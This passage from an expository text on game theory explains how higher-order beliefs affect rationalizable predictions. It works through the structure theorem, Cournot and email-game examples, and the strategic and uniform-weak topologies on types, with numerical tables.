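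His own theorem holds under much weaker assumptions. It uses a set of actions that begins with those that are dominant in some possible state. Each round adds every action that is the unique best reply to some belief about the payoff state and the other players' use of actions already in the set, until nothing new appears. If a type can justify a rationalizable action in the final set by a conjecture that uses only actions in the set, then some nearby type has that action as its only rationalizable one.

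Penta illustrates this with two people choosing the amount of a public good. Each proposes 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, and they receive the average of the two proposals. Both want the average to be as close as possible to θ, which can take the same five values. Only two proposals are ever dominant, 0 when θ is 0 and 1 when θ is 1, so richness fails. But when θ is 1/2, a player's best proposal is 1 minus the proposal she expects from the other. If she thinks he will propose 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 with probability 1/4, her unique best reply is 1/4. Other probabilities make 1/2 or 3/4 the unique best reply, so the final set contains all five proposals.

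When the players have common certainty that θ is 1/2, the obvious equilibrium is for both to propose 1/2. Yet every proposal from 0 to 1 is the only rationalizable one for some nearby type. This requires only that the players be unsure, at some high order of belief, about which amount is best, even if their preferences are ordinary and they understand the rules.

More generally, Penta shows that the full conclusions of the 2007 theorem hold if each player has two actions that are each dominant in some state, and if there is one state in which every action is the unique best reply to some mixture of the opponents' two such actions. A state with strategic complementarities meets the second requirement under some further conditions. Complementarity therefore only has to be possible, whereas global games assume that it is common knowledge.

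Weinstein and Yildiz (2011), in *Sensitivity of Equilibrium Behavior to Higher-Order Beliefs in Nice Games*, do not assume richness. In a *nice* game, each player chooses a number from an interval, such as a price or a quantity, and always has a single best choice. They fix one equilibrium for all finite models together and ask which actions it prescribes to types that share the same first k orders of belief. These are exactly the actions obtained by starting with all the actions that the equilibrium prescribes to any type and taking best replies k times, while holding the type's beliefs about the payoffs fixed.

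They apply this to a Cournot market, in which firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. With linear costs and enough firms, the researcher cannot rule out any output between zero and what a monopolist would produce. This holds even if it is common knowledge that payoffs are very close to their assumed values, and even if the firms know the exact values to any finite order.

A numerical example with linear demand shows how such small doubts can have such large effects. Suppose that five firms have a unit cost of 1 and that the price is 13 minus total output. A firm's best output is 6 minus half of what its four rivals produce together. In equilibrium each firm produces 2, and a monopolist would produce 6. If it were common certainty that the 13 was really 13.06, each firm would produce 2.01. Now consider a firm that is certain of 13 but also certain that its rivals have common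 certainty of 13.06. It produces 6 − 4.02 = 1.98. A firm that is certain of 13 and expects rivals of this second kind produces 2.04. Each further order of belief doubles the distance from 2:

| Orders of belief that match common certainty of 13 | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 2.16 |
| 6 | 2.64 |
| 7 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 4.56 |
| 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 |

With two firms, each step would halve the distance instead, and doubts at the tenth order would hardly matter. In *Impact of higher-order uncertainty*, Weinstein and Yildiz give a general condition under which high-order beliefs matter little, which they call global stability under uncertainty. When it holds, the maximum effect of beliefs above order k on equilibrium actions shrinks exponentially as k rises, so the modeller needs only a few orders for a good approximation. Whether a small model of a market is safe to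 use can therefore depend on the number of competitors.

### Games played over several stages

Richness cannot hold in most games in which players move in turn. Two plans that differ only in how Ann would respond to one of Bob's moves give her the same payoff if Bob does not make that move, so neither can be strictly dominant. Yi-Chun Chen showed in 2012 that the theorem still holds for finite games of this kind if every assignment of payoffs to final outcomes is possible.

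*Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2013) extends the result to games without a fixed end, provided that events in the distant future matter little, as they do when players discount future payoffs. For any rationalizable plan of a type and any number L, there is a nearby type whose rationalizable plans all agree with that plan for the first L moves.

The paper illustrates a weakness of this version of the theorem with a prisoner's dilemma played twice. One rationalizable plan is tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the other player's first move. Some nearby type has tit-for-tat as its only rationalizable plan, and two players of this type would cooperate in both rounds, though neither would have expected that. Copying cooperation in the last round is worthwhile for a player only if the other player's first-round cooperation changes her mind about the payoffs.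 Since she was initially almost sure that the payoffs were the usual ones, she must have considered his cooperation unlikely.

Weinstein and Yildiz remove this weakness for plans that are part of an equilibrium. They construct nearby types for whom the plan is the only rationalizable one and who also expect roughly what the equilibrium predicts. This leads to a stronger version of the *folk theorem*, the standard result that patient players in a repeated game can sustain almost any division of payoffs that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. For every payoff in the interior of that range, some small change in beliefs makes it the only rationalizable one. They call this an "unrefinable" folk theorem. It holds even if players have common knowledge of the discount factor and that they are repeating the same game, and are uncertain only about the payoffs in each round. Similarly,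 a small change in beliefs can make any outcome of Rubinstein's alternating-offers bargaining model the only rationalizable one, although standard theory predicts a single division.

Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, identifies exactly which payoff states such results need in finite games with several stages. Wang uses *weak rationalizability*, which assumes that players choose optimally at every stage and are initially commonly certain of this, but allows almost any belief after a surprise. The structure theorem holds if and only if every strategy that is rationalizable for some type is uniquely rationalizable for some type with the same information about payoffs. Generic uniqueness requires only that at least one of each type's rationalizable strategies has this property.

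The difference appears in a small entry game. Ann can opt out, which gives both players 2. If she enters, she and Bob simultaneously choose left or right. Each gets 3 if they match. If they do not, Bob gets 0 and Ann gets ω when she chose left or −ω when she chose right. Only Ann knows ω, but the players start with common certainty that it is 0. All of their strategies are then rationalizable. What the modeller can robustly predict depends on the other values of ω that he allows:

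| Possible values of ω | Robust prediction |
|---|---|
| 0 only | Any refinement is robust, because there are no other beliefs to consider |
| 0 and 4 | Ann enters and chooses left, and Bob chooses left |
| 0, 4 and −4 | No refinement is robust |

If ω is 4, entering and choosing left is dominant for Ann. If Bob believes that ω is 4, he therefore chooses left. If Ann knows that ω is 0 but expects Bob to have this belief, she also enters and chooses left. As long as ω cannot be −4, no similar chain can start towards right or opting out. If −4 is also possible, a chain towards right can start in the same way. If Ann then thinks Bob is equally likely to choose left through one chain or right through the other, she expects a payoff of only 1.5 from entering, so she opts out.

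Allowing for one more doubt can therefore sharpen a prediction, and allowing for another can undo the gain. Wang applies this to the *beer–quiche game*, a standard example from 1987. A stranger, who may be tough or weak, chooses a breakfast. The tough prefer beer and the weak prefer quiche, but both care more about avoiding a challenge from an onlooker, who wants to challenge only the weak. Suppose the only new doubt is whether the onlooker already knows if the stranger is tough or weak. If fewer than half of strangers are weak, the sharpest robust prediction is that both kinds drink beer and that the onlooker would challenge only someone who ordered quiche. The intuitive criterion, a well-known refinement, predicts the same.

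Wang also shows that *strong rationalizability*, which requires players to keep believing that their opponents are rational as long as the observed moves allow it, is a robust refinement whatever payoff states are possible. With rich enough payoff states, however, it excludes nothing that weak rationalizability allows, because almost any surprising move is then rational in some state. The negative results of 2007 and 2013 therefore matter most when the modeller cannot say which doubts the players might have. A modeller who can defend a short list of doubts may still be able to justify a refinement.

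## The strategic topology: beliefs compared by the behaviour they allow

Two of the types behind the structure theorem share their first fifty orders of belief, yet one must invest and the other must stay out. Such types are close in the product topology. In 2006, Dekel and colleagues proposed the *strategic topology*, which separates them. In this topology, two types are close if they have nearly the same rationalizable actions in every finite game. Closeness is therefore defined directly by behaviour, rather than by a distance between beliefs with which behaviour may not vary continuously.

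The definition of the strategic topology treats payoff states as labels, so that the game can vary while beliefs stay fixed. Different games can attach different payoffs, within a fixed bound, to a state called "good". This fits poorly with the view that the universal type space already describes all of the players' uncertainty, including about payoffs. But auction theory and mechanism design also separate what people believe from the game they play.

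### The smallest loss that permits an action

For a type t, an action a and a game G, let

h(t | a, G) = the smallest ε ≥ 0 for which a ∈ R(t, G, ε).

If a is rationalizable for t, then h is 0. Otherwise, h is the loss that players would have to tolerate, at every step of the reasoning, for a to survive.

In the game where a successful investment yields 1 and a failed one yields −2, suppose players may mishear the announcement, with an error rate e of up to one third. A player who heard "good" can then expect at most 3(1 − e)² − 2 from investing, so h is 2 − 3(1 − e)² when that number is positive and 0 otherwise.

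Now suppose that the players learn about the good state through the endless email exchange, with a loss rate q below 1/2. Every type from Ann₁ onwards assigns probability 1/(2 − q) to the type before it. If that type stays out, investing pays at most

(1 − q)/(2 − q) − 2/(2 − q) = −(1 + q)/(2 − q).

Investing is therefore eliminated for every type in the chain when ε is below (1 + q)/(2 − q). Once ε reaches that value, investing survives for Ann₁ and all later types, so h equals (1 + q)/(2 − q) for each of them.

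| Ann's position | h for investing |
|---|---|
| The good state is common certainty | 0 |
| She heard "good", error rate 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| She heard "good", error rate 0.2 | 0.08 |
| She heard "good", error rate 0.1 | 0 |
| Endless exchange, loss rate 0.1, any number of messages from 1 up | 0.579 |
| Endless exchange, loss rate 0.001, any number of messages from 1 up | 0.501 |

For one action in one game, the distance between two types is the difference between their values of h. To combine all games into a single distance, Dekel and colleagues take the largest difference among games with m actions per player, and add up the results with weights that shrink as m grows:

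d(t, t′) = Σₘ βᵐ sup |h(t | a, G) − h(t′ | a, G)|, with 0 < β < 1.

If β is 1/2, games with two actions have a weight of 1/4, so every type in the email exchange is more than 1/8 away from common certainty of the good state.

The distance also separates the structure theorem's two chains of types. In that investment game, both actions are rationalizable when θ = 0.4 is common certainty. The chain whose types must invest starts from a player for whom θ = 1.2 is common certainty, and she loses at least 0.2 by staying out. If players tolerate a loss of 0.2, she may stay out, and then so may every later type in the chain. So h for staying out is 0.2 for every type in the chain, however long it is. In the other chain, h for investing is always 0.4.

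Uniqueness is therefore not generic in the strategic topology. If a type has two strictly rationalizable actions, both remain rationalizable for all types close enough to it. Multiplicity appears exceptional only when closeness means agreement order by order.

### Why the definition tolerates small losses

The reason is exact ties, like the one in the announcement example at an error rate of about 18.4%. Suppose a ticket costs 0.6 and pays 1 if the state is good. Buying is rationalizable for a player who assigns probability 0.6 to the good state, but not for one who assigns it 0.5999. With ε, the difference between them is small, because the second player's expected loss from buying is only 0.0001.

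The problem also arises with higher-order beliefs. Chen and Xiong note in *Topologies on Types: Connections* (2008) that any two distinct hierarchies lead to different behaviour in some game. So if two types were close only when they had exactly the same rationalizable actions in every game, no two distinct types would be close. Behaviour would then be trivially continuous, and no type could approximate another.

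The bound on payoffs matters for a similar reason. If the ticket's price and prize were a million times larger, the mistake would cost 100 instead of 0.0001. Without a bound, for any two types, some game would separate them by a large amount. Dekel and colleagues point out that when bidders' valuations are slightly correlated, an auctioneer can extract all their profit only if payoffs are unbounded, so they do not see how their results could help settle how typical that outcome is.

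### The demanding direction

A sequence of types t¹, t², … converges to t in the strategic topology if, for every game G and action a, there are numbers εₙ that fall to zero such that

1. h(t | a, G) ≤ h(tⁿ | a, G) + εₙ, and
2. h(tⁿ | a, G) ≤ h(t | a, G) + εₙ.

These two conditions are upper and lower hemicontinuity, restated in terms of h. The second allows ties by requiring only that an action rationalizable for t be ε-rationalizable for types near t.

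Dekel and colleagues prove that the first condition holds exactly when the types converge in the product topology. The second condition implies the first, so it alone is enough for strategic convergence. The email types satisfy only the first condition.

To show that the second condition implies convergence at each order, they use a game in which players report their beliefs. Ann reports a probability distribution r over payoff states and receives

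2r(θ) − Σ r(θ′)²

when the true state is θ, where the sum runs over all states. With two states, a player who assigns probability p to the good state but reports r loses 2(p − r)² compared with an honest report. Someone who believes 0.9 and reports 0.8 loses 0.02. The same rule rewards a second report, in which Ann predicts the state together with Bob's first report, and a third, in which she predicts the state and his first two reports. The game must be finite, so players choose reports from a grid. If the grid is fine enough, only reports close to a player's true beliefs are rationalizable, up to whatever order the game covers.

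Now suppose that the k-order beliefs of tⁿ do not converge to those of t. Then some report that is rationalizable for t gives tⁿ a payoff at least a fixed amount below that of its best report, for infinitely many n, so the second condition fails.

### Finite models can approximate any type

Mertens and Zamir's finite approximations may give the wrong predictions because they are close to the types they approximate only in the product topology. The main theorem of the 2006 paper removes this problem by showing that finite types are dense in the strategic topology, which means every type has finite types arbitrarily close to it.

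The proof builds a finite model out of behaviour:

1. Fix the number of actions. Changing every payoff by at most δ changes h by at most 2δ, so a finite list of games can stand in for all games of that size.
2. For each type, record the value of h for every action in every game on the list, rounded up to a multiple of some small number. Only finitely many records are possible.
3. Treat each record as a type in a new model. To give it beliefs, pick any original type with that record and translate its belief about the other player's type into a belief about the other player's record.
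4. Check that every action that was ε-rationalizable for an original type, for ε a multiple of the rounding unit, is still ε-rationalizable for its record. It is, because the conjecture that justified the action translates in the same way.

So h for the record exceeds h for the original type by at most a small amount. This satisfies the second condition for convergence, which implies the first.

The theorem guarantees that for any given game, some finite model gives nearly the right predictions, but not that a particular small model does. The models in the proof can be enormous. With only two players, two actions each, two states and payoffs of −1, 0 or 1, there are 3¹⁶ (about 43 million) games, and each record covers all of them. Dekel and colleagues say that their theorem gives "only limited support" for using simple models.

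Finite types are also rare by another topological standard, because they form a set of *first category*, a countable union of closed sets that each contain no open set. The fractions on the number line are rare in the same sense, even though they come arbitrarily close to every number.

Dekel and colleagues show that finite models with a common prior are not enough, using a trade that Ann and Bob can each accept or refuse. If both accept, Ann gains 1 and Bob loses 2 in state L, and the reverse happens in state R. A player who accepts alone loses 2, and refusing always gives 0. If it is common certainty that Ann is sure the state is L and Bob is sure it is R, accepting is rationalizable for both.

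If the players have a common prior and tolerate a loss of 1/4, Ann can accept only if she assigns probability at least 7/12 to the event that the state is L and Bob's type can accept, because 7/12 − 2 × 5/12 = −1/4. Bob must assign at least the same probability to the event that the state is R and Ann's type can accept. Averaged over the common prior, these requirements would make the probabilities of L and R, conditional on both players being able to accept, sum to more than 1, which is impossible. So in the strategic topology, no finite type with a common prior is close to the players who disagree, although finite common-prior types are dense in the product topology.

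In *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024) consider only models with a common prior, judged ex ante, and reach a different result. They treat two models as close if the players are very likely to have approximate common knowledge that their beliefs are close. Under this definition, finite models in which each type has a different first-order belief are dense. In such models, as in much applied work, first-order beliefs determine all higher-order beliefs. This does not contradict the trading example, whose players have no common prior.

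### One standard for all games

The finite model in the proof depends on the number of actions and on the accuracy required. This is a problem for someone who has not yet chosen the game, such as an auction designer. She might replace a complicated description of the bidders' beliefs with a finite one, find the best auction for it and use that auction with the real bidders. That auction may have many possible bids, and the approximation may be poor for that game. With β = 1/2, the strategic distance gives games with twenty actions a weight of about one in a million, so two types can be very close in this distance and still behave very differently in such games.

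The *uniform strategic topology* avoids this by giving all games equal weight:

d*(t, t′) = sup |h(t | a, G) − h(t′ | a, G)|,

where the supremum covers every action in every finite game within the payoff bound. *Value-based distance between the information structures* (2019) describes the difference between the two topologies as one of the order of quantifiers. In the strategic topology, how far along a sequence we must go to reach a given accuracy can depend on the game. In the uniform version, one answer has to work for every game.

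Dekel and colleagues think the uniform requirement is too demanding for most purposes. In a game with very many actions, they expect neighbouring actions, such as bids a cent apart, to have similar payoffs, but the uniform version allows games in which they do not. This is a fair reason to prefer the weaker topology when the game is known. The uniform version seems right for the designer unless she can rule out such games in advance.

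The 2006 paper also stated that finite types are not dense in the uniform version, which would make that version strictly finer than the strategic topology. The proof had a gap because it relied on a claim that uniform strategic convergence is equivalent to another kind of convergence, in which the expected values of all bounded functions of the state and of the other player's beliefs up to any finite order converge at one rate. Chen and Xiong (2008), in *“Topologies on types”: Correction*, give a counterexample to this claim. Let t be a type with common certainty that the state is 0, and let tⁿ be a type with common certainty that both players assign probability 1 − 1/n to that state. Take the function that equals 1 if the other player is certain that the state is 0, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 1 for t and 0 for every tⁿ. Yet behaviour converges at one rate across all games, because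 the beliefs of tⁿ differ from those of t by only 1/n at every order.

The conclusion was still correct. In *Topologies on Types: Connections*, Chen and Xiong construct a type that no sequence of finite types approximates uniformly. The player is certain that the state is 1, certain that the other player is certain that it is 0, and so on, with the states at successive orders running 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, each run one longer than the last. In a suitable game where players try to match both the state and each other's actions, this player can justify an action that spells out a long stretch of the pattern. A finite type cannot, because following its beliefs from one player to the other eventually leads back to a type already visited, whereas the pattern never repeats. For every finite type, h differs between the two types by at least one sixteenth of the payoff bound in some game of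 this kind.

### Closeness without a description of beliefs

A single game can show that two types are far apart, as the email game does, but showing that they are close requires an argument that covers every finite game. Dekel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not characterised their topology in terms of beliefs. This is a serious limitation for a modeller who wants to know which features of the players' beliefs he has to get right. The continuity of behaviour in the strategic topology does not identify those features, because it holds by construction.

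Chen and colleagues explain that the strategic topology is still useful as a benchmark because it imposes only the restrictions on changes in beliefs that are needed to make rationalizable behaviour continuous. If a modeller allows for any larger set of changes, their prediction will be fragile in some game.

A modeller who studies only one game doesn't need to compare types across all games. Gossner and Veiel (2026), in *Strategic Type Spaces*, fix a finite game and describe each type only by the actions that survive each round of elimination. In the investment game where failure costs 2, staying out always survives, so the round at which investing is eliminated, if it ever is, fully describes a type. They show that, for any finite game, a finite automaton (a machine with finitely many internal states) can generate all the possible descriptions. This is much simpler than the universal type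 space, but it doesn't help a designer who hasn't yet chosen the game.

Later work found the conditions on beliefs that had been missing for comparisons across games. The uniform version of the strategic topology corresponds to closeness of beliefs at every order at once. The strategic topology itself corresponds to a weaker condition, based on finite partitions of types called frames.

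## The uniform-weak topology: beliefs compared at every order at once

In 2010, Chen and colleagues proposed a distance between types that uses beliefs alone. It measures how far apart two types are at each order of belief and takes the largest of these distances. This distance defines the *uniform-weak topology*, which matches the uniform strategic topology.

### The Prohorov distance

Comparing two probability distributions by the event on which their probabilities differ most is too strict for beliefs about beliefs. Suppose one type of Ann is certain that Bob assigns probability exactly 0.5 to the good state, and another is certain that he assigns 0.501. The first type gives probability 1 to the event "Bob assigns exactly 0.5" and the second gives it 0, so this measure puts them as far apart as two beliefs can be.

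The *Prohorov distance* allows a small shift in the event as well as a small change in its probability. Let E^δ be the event E enlarged to include every point less than δ away from it. The distance between two distributions μ and μ′ is the smallest δ (strictly, the infimum) for which

μ(E) ≤ μ′(E^δ) + δ for every event E.

The distance between the two types of Ann is then only 0.001.

Suppose instead that the second type thinks it 97% likely that Bob assigns 0.52 to the good state and 3% likely that he assigns 0.9. Let E be the event that he assigns exactly 0.5, to which the first type gives probability 1. The enlarged event includes 0.52 only if δ is above 0.02. Its probability is then 0.97, so the inequality also requires δ to be at least 0.03, and the distance is 0.03. If we replace 0.52 with 0.55, the distance rises to 0.05, because the enlarged event includes 0.55 only if δ is above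 0.05.

### From each order to all orders

Chen and colleagues apply this measure one order at a time. Two different payoff states are at distance 1. The first-order distance d¹(s, t) between two types of the same player is the Prohorov distance between their beliefs about the state. With two states, it is simply the difference between the probabilities they assign to the good one. The second-order distance d² compares their joint beliefs about the state and the other player's first-order belief, and it uses d¹ to judge which of the other player's beliefs are near each other. In general, dᵏ is the Prohorov distance between k-order beliefs, where the distance between two pairs (θ, u) and (θ′, u′) of a state and a belief is

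max{d⁰(θ, θ′), dᵏ⁻¹(u, u′)},

and d⁰ is the distance between states. The uniform-weak distance is the largest of all these distances:

w(s, t) = supₖ dᵏ(s, t).

A sequence of types converges in the product topology if dᵏ goes to zero for each k separately. It converges in the uniform-weak topology if w goes to zero, so that a single rate of convergence covers every order.

The table shows how far three types from earlier examples are from common certainty. Ann in the first column has heard "good" in the misheard announcement, with an error rate of 5%. Ann₅₀ is in the endless email exchange, with a loss rate of 5% and equally likely states. U₅₀ is from the structure theorem, and its beliefs match common certainty of θ = 0.4 for fifty orders and then end in certainty that θ is 1.2.

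| Order of belief | Ann heard "good" | Ann₅₀ | U₅₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 50 | 0.0975 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 to 99 | 0.0975 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 and above | 0.0975 | 0.513 | 1 |
| Uniform-weak distance | 0.0975 | 0.513 | 1 |

The misheard announcement looks like the worst approximation when we compare beliefs at any fixed number of low orders, but it is the best when all orders count equally.

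Ann₅₀'s distance jumps at order 100, when the chance that her last message was lost begins to matter. That chance is 1/(2 − q), where q is the loss rate. Further messages move the jump to a higher order but don't make it smaller.

Some changes to beliefs are small at every order even though they bring in very strange possibilities. Take any two types t and t′ of Ann, and let tⁿ be a type whose belief is a mixture, with weight 1 − 1/n on the belief of t and weight 1/n on the belief of t′. For every event E,

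tⁿ(E) ≥ (1 − 1/n) t(E) ≥ t(E) − 1/n.

So tⁿ is at most 1/n away from t at every order, whatever t′ believes. If n is 100, the distance is at most 0.01. A modeller can therefore ignore a possibility that a player thinks is 1% likely, even if it involves opponents whose beliefs are nothing like those in the model. U₅₀'s doubt is different because it appears only fifty steps down the hierarchy of beliefs, but its probability there is not small.

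### Common p-belief as a special case

A type's uniform-weak distance from common certainty of a state θ is 1 − p, where p is the highest number for which the type has common p-belief of θ. A type with common certainty of θ gives probability 1 to the combination of θ and an opponent who also has common certainty of θ. Another type is within 1 − p of that type at order k if it gives probability at least p to the combination of θ and an opponent who is within 1 − p of common certainty at order k − 1. Applying this condition at every order gives the list of conditions that defines common p-belief.

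Unlike common p-belief, the uniform-weak distance can also compare two models in which the players are uncertain about the payoffs. Suppose the modeller assumes that players mishear an announcement 10% of the time, when the true rate is 12%. Closeness to common certainty is of little use here, because the good state is only common 0.81-belief even in the modeller's own model. But the type who heard "good" in the modeller's model is only 0.036 away from the type who heard "good" in the true model. The first assigns probability 0.81 to the state being good and the opponent also having heard "good", while the second assigns 0.7744. Their probabilities differ by no more than this on any other event.

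A modeller can also start from the email exchange itself. Chen and colleagues show in their 2017 paper that as the loss rate converges to q, the type with any given number on the screen converges uniform-weakly to the type with the same number in the exchange with loss rate q. With equally likely states and loss rates of 10% and 11%, players with the same number on their screens in the two exchanges are at most 0.0082 apart. Predictions for people in an endless exchange are therefore robust to a small mistake about the network's loss rate, although they differ from the predictions for people with common certainty.

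### Close beliefs lead to similar behaviour

The main theorem of the 2010 paper says that if payoffs lie between −M and M,

uniform strategic distance ≤ 4M × uniform-weak distance.

For example, suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and two types are 0.01 apart. Then, in every finite game, any action rationalizable for one type is 0.04-rationalizable for the other.

The factor of 4M arises because the gain from choosing one action instead of another lies between −2M and 2M. If a player moves probability δ from the most favourable case to the least favourable one, her expected gain falls by at most 4Mδ.

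The proof is by induction on the rounds of elimination. It shows that if dᵏ(s, t) is less than δ, any action that survives k rounds for t when players tolerate a loss of γ also survives k rounds for s when they tolerate a loss of γ + 4Mδ.

In round one, Ann may conjecture anything about Bob's action. Suppose action a survives for t. For any alternative, we can rank the payoff states by how much a gains over it if Bob does whatever favours a most. Since s is within δ of t, s gives the top state at most δ less probability than t does, and the same holds for the top two states together, the top three, and so on. The expected gain from a under these favourable conjectures is therefore at most 4Mδ lower for s than for t.

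From round two onwards, Ann can only conjecture that each type of Bob plays actions that have survived for that type. Her type s therefore may not be able to use the conjecture that worked for t, even if their beliefs are almost the same. The ticket in the earlier example is worth buying for a Bob who assigns 0.6 to the good state, but not for one who assigns 0.5999. If t is certain that Bob assigns 0.6 and s is certain that he assigns 0.5999, t can conjecture that he buys but s cannot. Because a conjecture can change abruptly between neighbouring types of Bob, a small change in Ann's belief can have a large effect on her expected payoff.

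Chen and colleagues solve this by giving s a conjecture of her own, in which Bob may lose a further 4Mδ. With that allowance, the induction hypothesis implies that every action that survived for one type of Bob survives for all types within δ of it. In the ticket example, s can conjecture that Bob buys, since he loses only 0.0001 by doing so. The proof then ranks combinations of a payoff state and a set of surviving actions for Bob, just as it ranked states in round one. The same calculation shows that Ann again loses at most 4Mδ.

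This argument uses a different conjecture for each alternative to a, but rationalizability requires a single conjecture that works against all of them. By a minimax theorem, an action survives a round if, for every alternative, including random mixtures of actions, some permitted conjecture makes the action good enough compared with that alternative.

The losses don't accumulate, because an extra tolerance of 4Mδ for Bob justifies the same extra tolerance for Ann, which justifies the same for Bob in the next round. The bound is therefore the same after any number of rounds.

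The bound can be very loose for a particular game. In the investment game where success pays 1 and failure costs 2, M is 2. With an error rate of 20%, a player who heard "good" is 0.36 away from common certainty, so the theorem bounds the loss at 2.88. But investing becomes rationalizable for her once players tolerate a loss of 0.08.

### Distant beliefs and the games that reveal them

The theorem leaves open whether types with very different beliefs might still behave alike in every game. Chen and colleagues showed in 2010 that this cannot happen for finite types. For any finite type t and any sequence of types that does not converge to t uniform-weakly, they construct a game with an action that is strictly rationalizable for t, while infinitely many types in the sequence do not have it as a strictly rationalizable action. The strategic, uniform strategic and uniform-weak topologies are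 therefore equivalent near a finite type.

In the game, each player reports a probability distribution over the payoff state and the other player's type. The permitted reports form a finite grid that includes the belief of every type in t's finite model, so a player can name a type by reporting its belief. If Bob names a type, Ann receives a score like the one Dekel and colleagues used, which is highest on average for an honest report. If Bob names no type, Ann gets a small penalty if she named none either and a much larger one if she named a type. Naming a type is therefore worthwhile only if she expects Bob to name one too.

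If all the types in the model name themselves, each plays a best reply, so naming t is rationalizable for t. Now suppose the beliefs of a type s are far from those of t at some order k. If they differ at the first order, s cannot justify naming t in round one. If they differ only at a higher order, earlier rounds have ruled out naming a type u for every type of Bob whose lower-order beliefs are far from u's. So s cannot think Bob is more likely to name u than to have lower-order beliefs close to u's. At least one of the resulting probabilities is too low to match t's belief, and some other report gives s a higher payoff by at least a fixed margin.

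When the model contains only common certainty of one state, the game is much like the email game. A player can name common certainty without a loss only if that state is very likely the true one and the other player is very likely to name common certainty too.

Dekel and colleagues had also used a game of reported beliefs, but their game covers a fixed number of orders. Covering more orders takes more actions, and the margin shrinks to zero, so this approach doesn't work for a sequence like the email types, whose beliefs first depart from common certainty at higher and higher orders. When players need to coordinate, a single game with a fixed number of actions and a fixed margin can test every order.

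The 2010 paper conjectured that uniform-weak and uniform strategic convergence are equivalent for infinite types too. The same four economists proved this in 2017, using a game built from bets. Suppose t assigns 0.9 to the good state and s assigns 0.8. Offer both of them a bet against the good state on terms that are fair for t, which pays 0.9 if the state is bad and loses 0.1 if it is good. Type t breaks even, so refusing the bet is rationalizable for her. Type s expects

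0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.1

from accepting, which is exactly the difference between their beliefs. To reveal a difference at the second order, the game lets Ann bet on the state together with Bob's choice among his own bets, since that choice reflects his first-order belief. Each further order adds another layer. If two types differ by more than ε at any order, the paper's game separates them by at least ε/2, with payoffs that always stay between −5 and 3.

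The construction applies directly when t is finite. For an infinite t, the proof finds a finite type that is almost identical up to order k and uses the 4M bound to control the remaining error. Rescaling the payoffs gives a bound in the other direction, so that altogether

(M/10) × uniform-weak distance ≤ uniform strategic distance ≤ 4M × uniform-weak distance.

If two types are 0.5 apart, for instance, their tolerances for some action differ by about 0.05 or more in some game with payoffs between −1 and 1. The betting games have more actions as the order rises. This doesn't matter for the uniform strategic topology, but the ordinary strategic topology gives large games little weight, so some sequences of types converge in it without converging uniform-weakly.

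### What finite models cannot approximate

The email game also gives a simple example of beliefs that no finite model can approximate uniformly. Chen and colleagues use a version in which the network loses half of all messages and the two states are equally likely. Every type except Ann₀ then assigns probability 2/3 to the type just before it in the chain and 1/3 to the type just after it. They show that any two types of the same player in the chain are at least 2/3 apart, and that every finite type is at least 1/3 from every type in the chain.

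To see why, suppose that some finite model contained a type less than 1/3 away from Bob₀. Bob₀ gives probability 1/3 to Ann₁, so the nearby type would have to give positive probability to a type less than 1/3 away from Ann₁. By the same reasoning, the model would need a type less than 1/3 away from Bob₁, another for Ann₂, and so on. The email types are at least 2/3 apart, so no type can be less than 1/3 away from two of them, and the model would need infinitely many types.

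Finite types also behave differently from email types. For each finite type and each email type, there are games in which the tolerances needed for some action differ by M/6, or by amounts arbitrarily close to it. So although finite types are dense in the strategic topology, no finite model can closely match the email players' behaviour in all games at once.

Chen and colleagues go further and prove that finite types are *nowhere dense* in both uniform topologies, which means that the set of types that finite types can approximate arbitrarily well contains no open set. Mixing Bob₀'s belief from the email exchange into any finite type of Bob, with weight 1/10, gives a new type at most 0.1 away from the original. But the new type assigns probability 1/15 to facing Ann₀, and no finite type has an opponent much like her. The paper adds a side bet to a game in which Ann₀ can justify an action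 that the opponents in a given finite model cannot. The bet pays M/2 if Ann takes that action and costs M/28 if she doesn't. The mixed type expects to break even, while the finite type is sure to lose M/28.

The result rules out perfect accuracy in the limit near finite types, but finite models can still be good approximations there. The original finite type approximates the mixed type to within 0.1, and the 4M bound applies to the two of them. With a weight of 1/1000 instead, the finite model would be off by at most 0.001. The email types are a more serious problem for applied work, because every finite model is far from them.

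No countable list of types, finite or infinite, comes close to all the others either. As in Chen and Xiong's example, each infinite sequence of zeros and ones defines a player who is certain that the state is the first entry, certain that the other player is certain that it is the second, and so on. Two different sequences give types at distance 1, because at the first entry where they differ, one type is certain of one state and the other is certain of the opposite one. No type on the list can be within 1/2 of more than one of these types, and there are uncountably many of them, so the list must miss some. In the product and strategic topologies, by contrast, a countable set of finite types can approximate every type.

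### Why the choice of distance matters

Several distances, including the Prohorov distance, define the same notion of convergence at any fixed order of belief, but they can define different notions once we take the largest value over all orders.

The *bounded Lipschitz distance* compares expected values instead of probabilities. It is the largest difference between two distributions' expected values for a function that takes values between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than the distance between points. Suppose Ann assigns probability 99% to the state being good and Bob having the same kind of belief as she does, and 1% to the state being bad and Bob having common certainty of that. She has common 0.99-belief of the good state, so her uniform-weak distance from common certainty of the good state is 0.01.

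Her first-order expectation is the probability she assigns to the good state. Her second-order expectation is her expectation of the probability Bob assigns to it, her third is her expectation of his expectation of the probability she assigns to it, and so on. Her expectation at order k is 0.99ᵏ, whereas under common certainty it is 1 at every order.

| Order of belief | Repeated expectation | Gap from common certainty |
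|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.634 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

The bounded Lipschitz distance is at least as large as this gap at each order, so its largest value is at least 1. Replacing 1% with a smaller doubt only makes the gap grow more slowly. If the uniform-weak topology used the bounded Lipschitz distance, even beliefs with common p-belief for p very close to 1 could be far from common certainty. The Prohorov distance avoids this by using a single δ to bound both the probability left over and the distance the rest has moved. The δ that covers a 1% doubt at one order therefore also covers a 1% doubt at the next.

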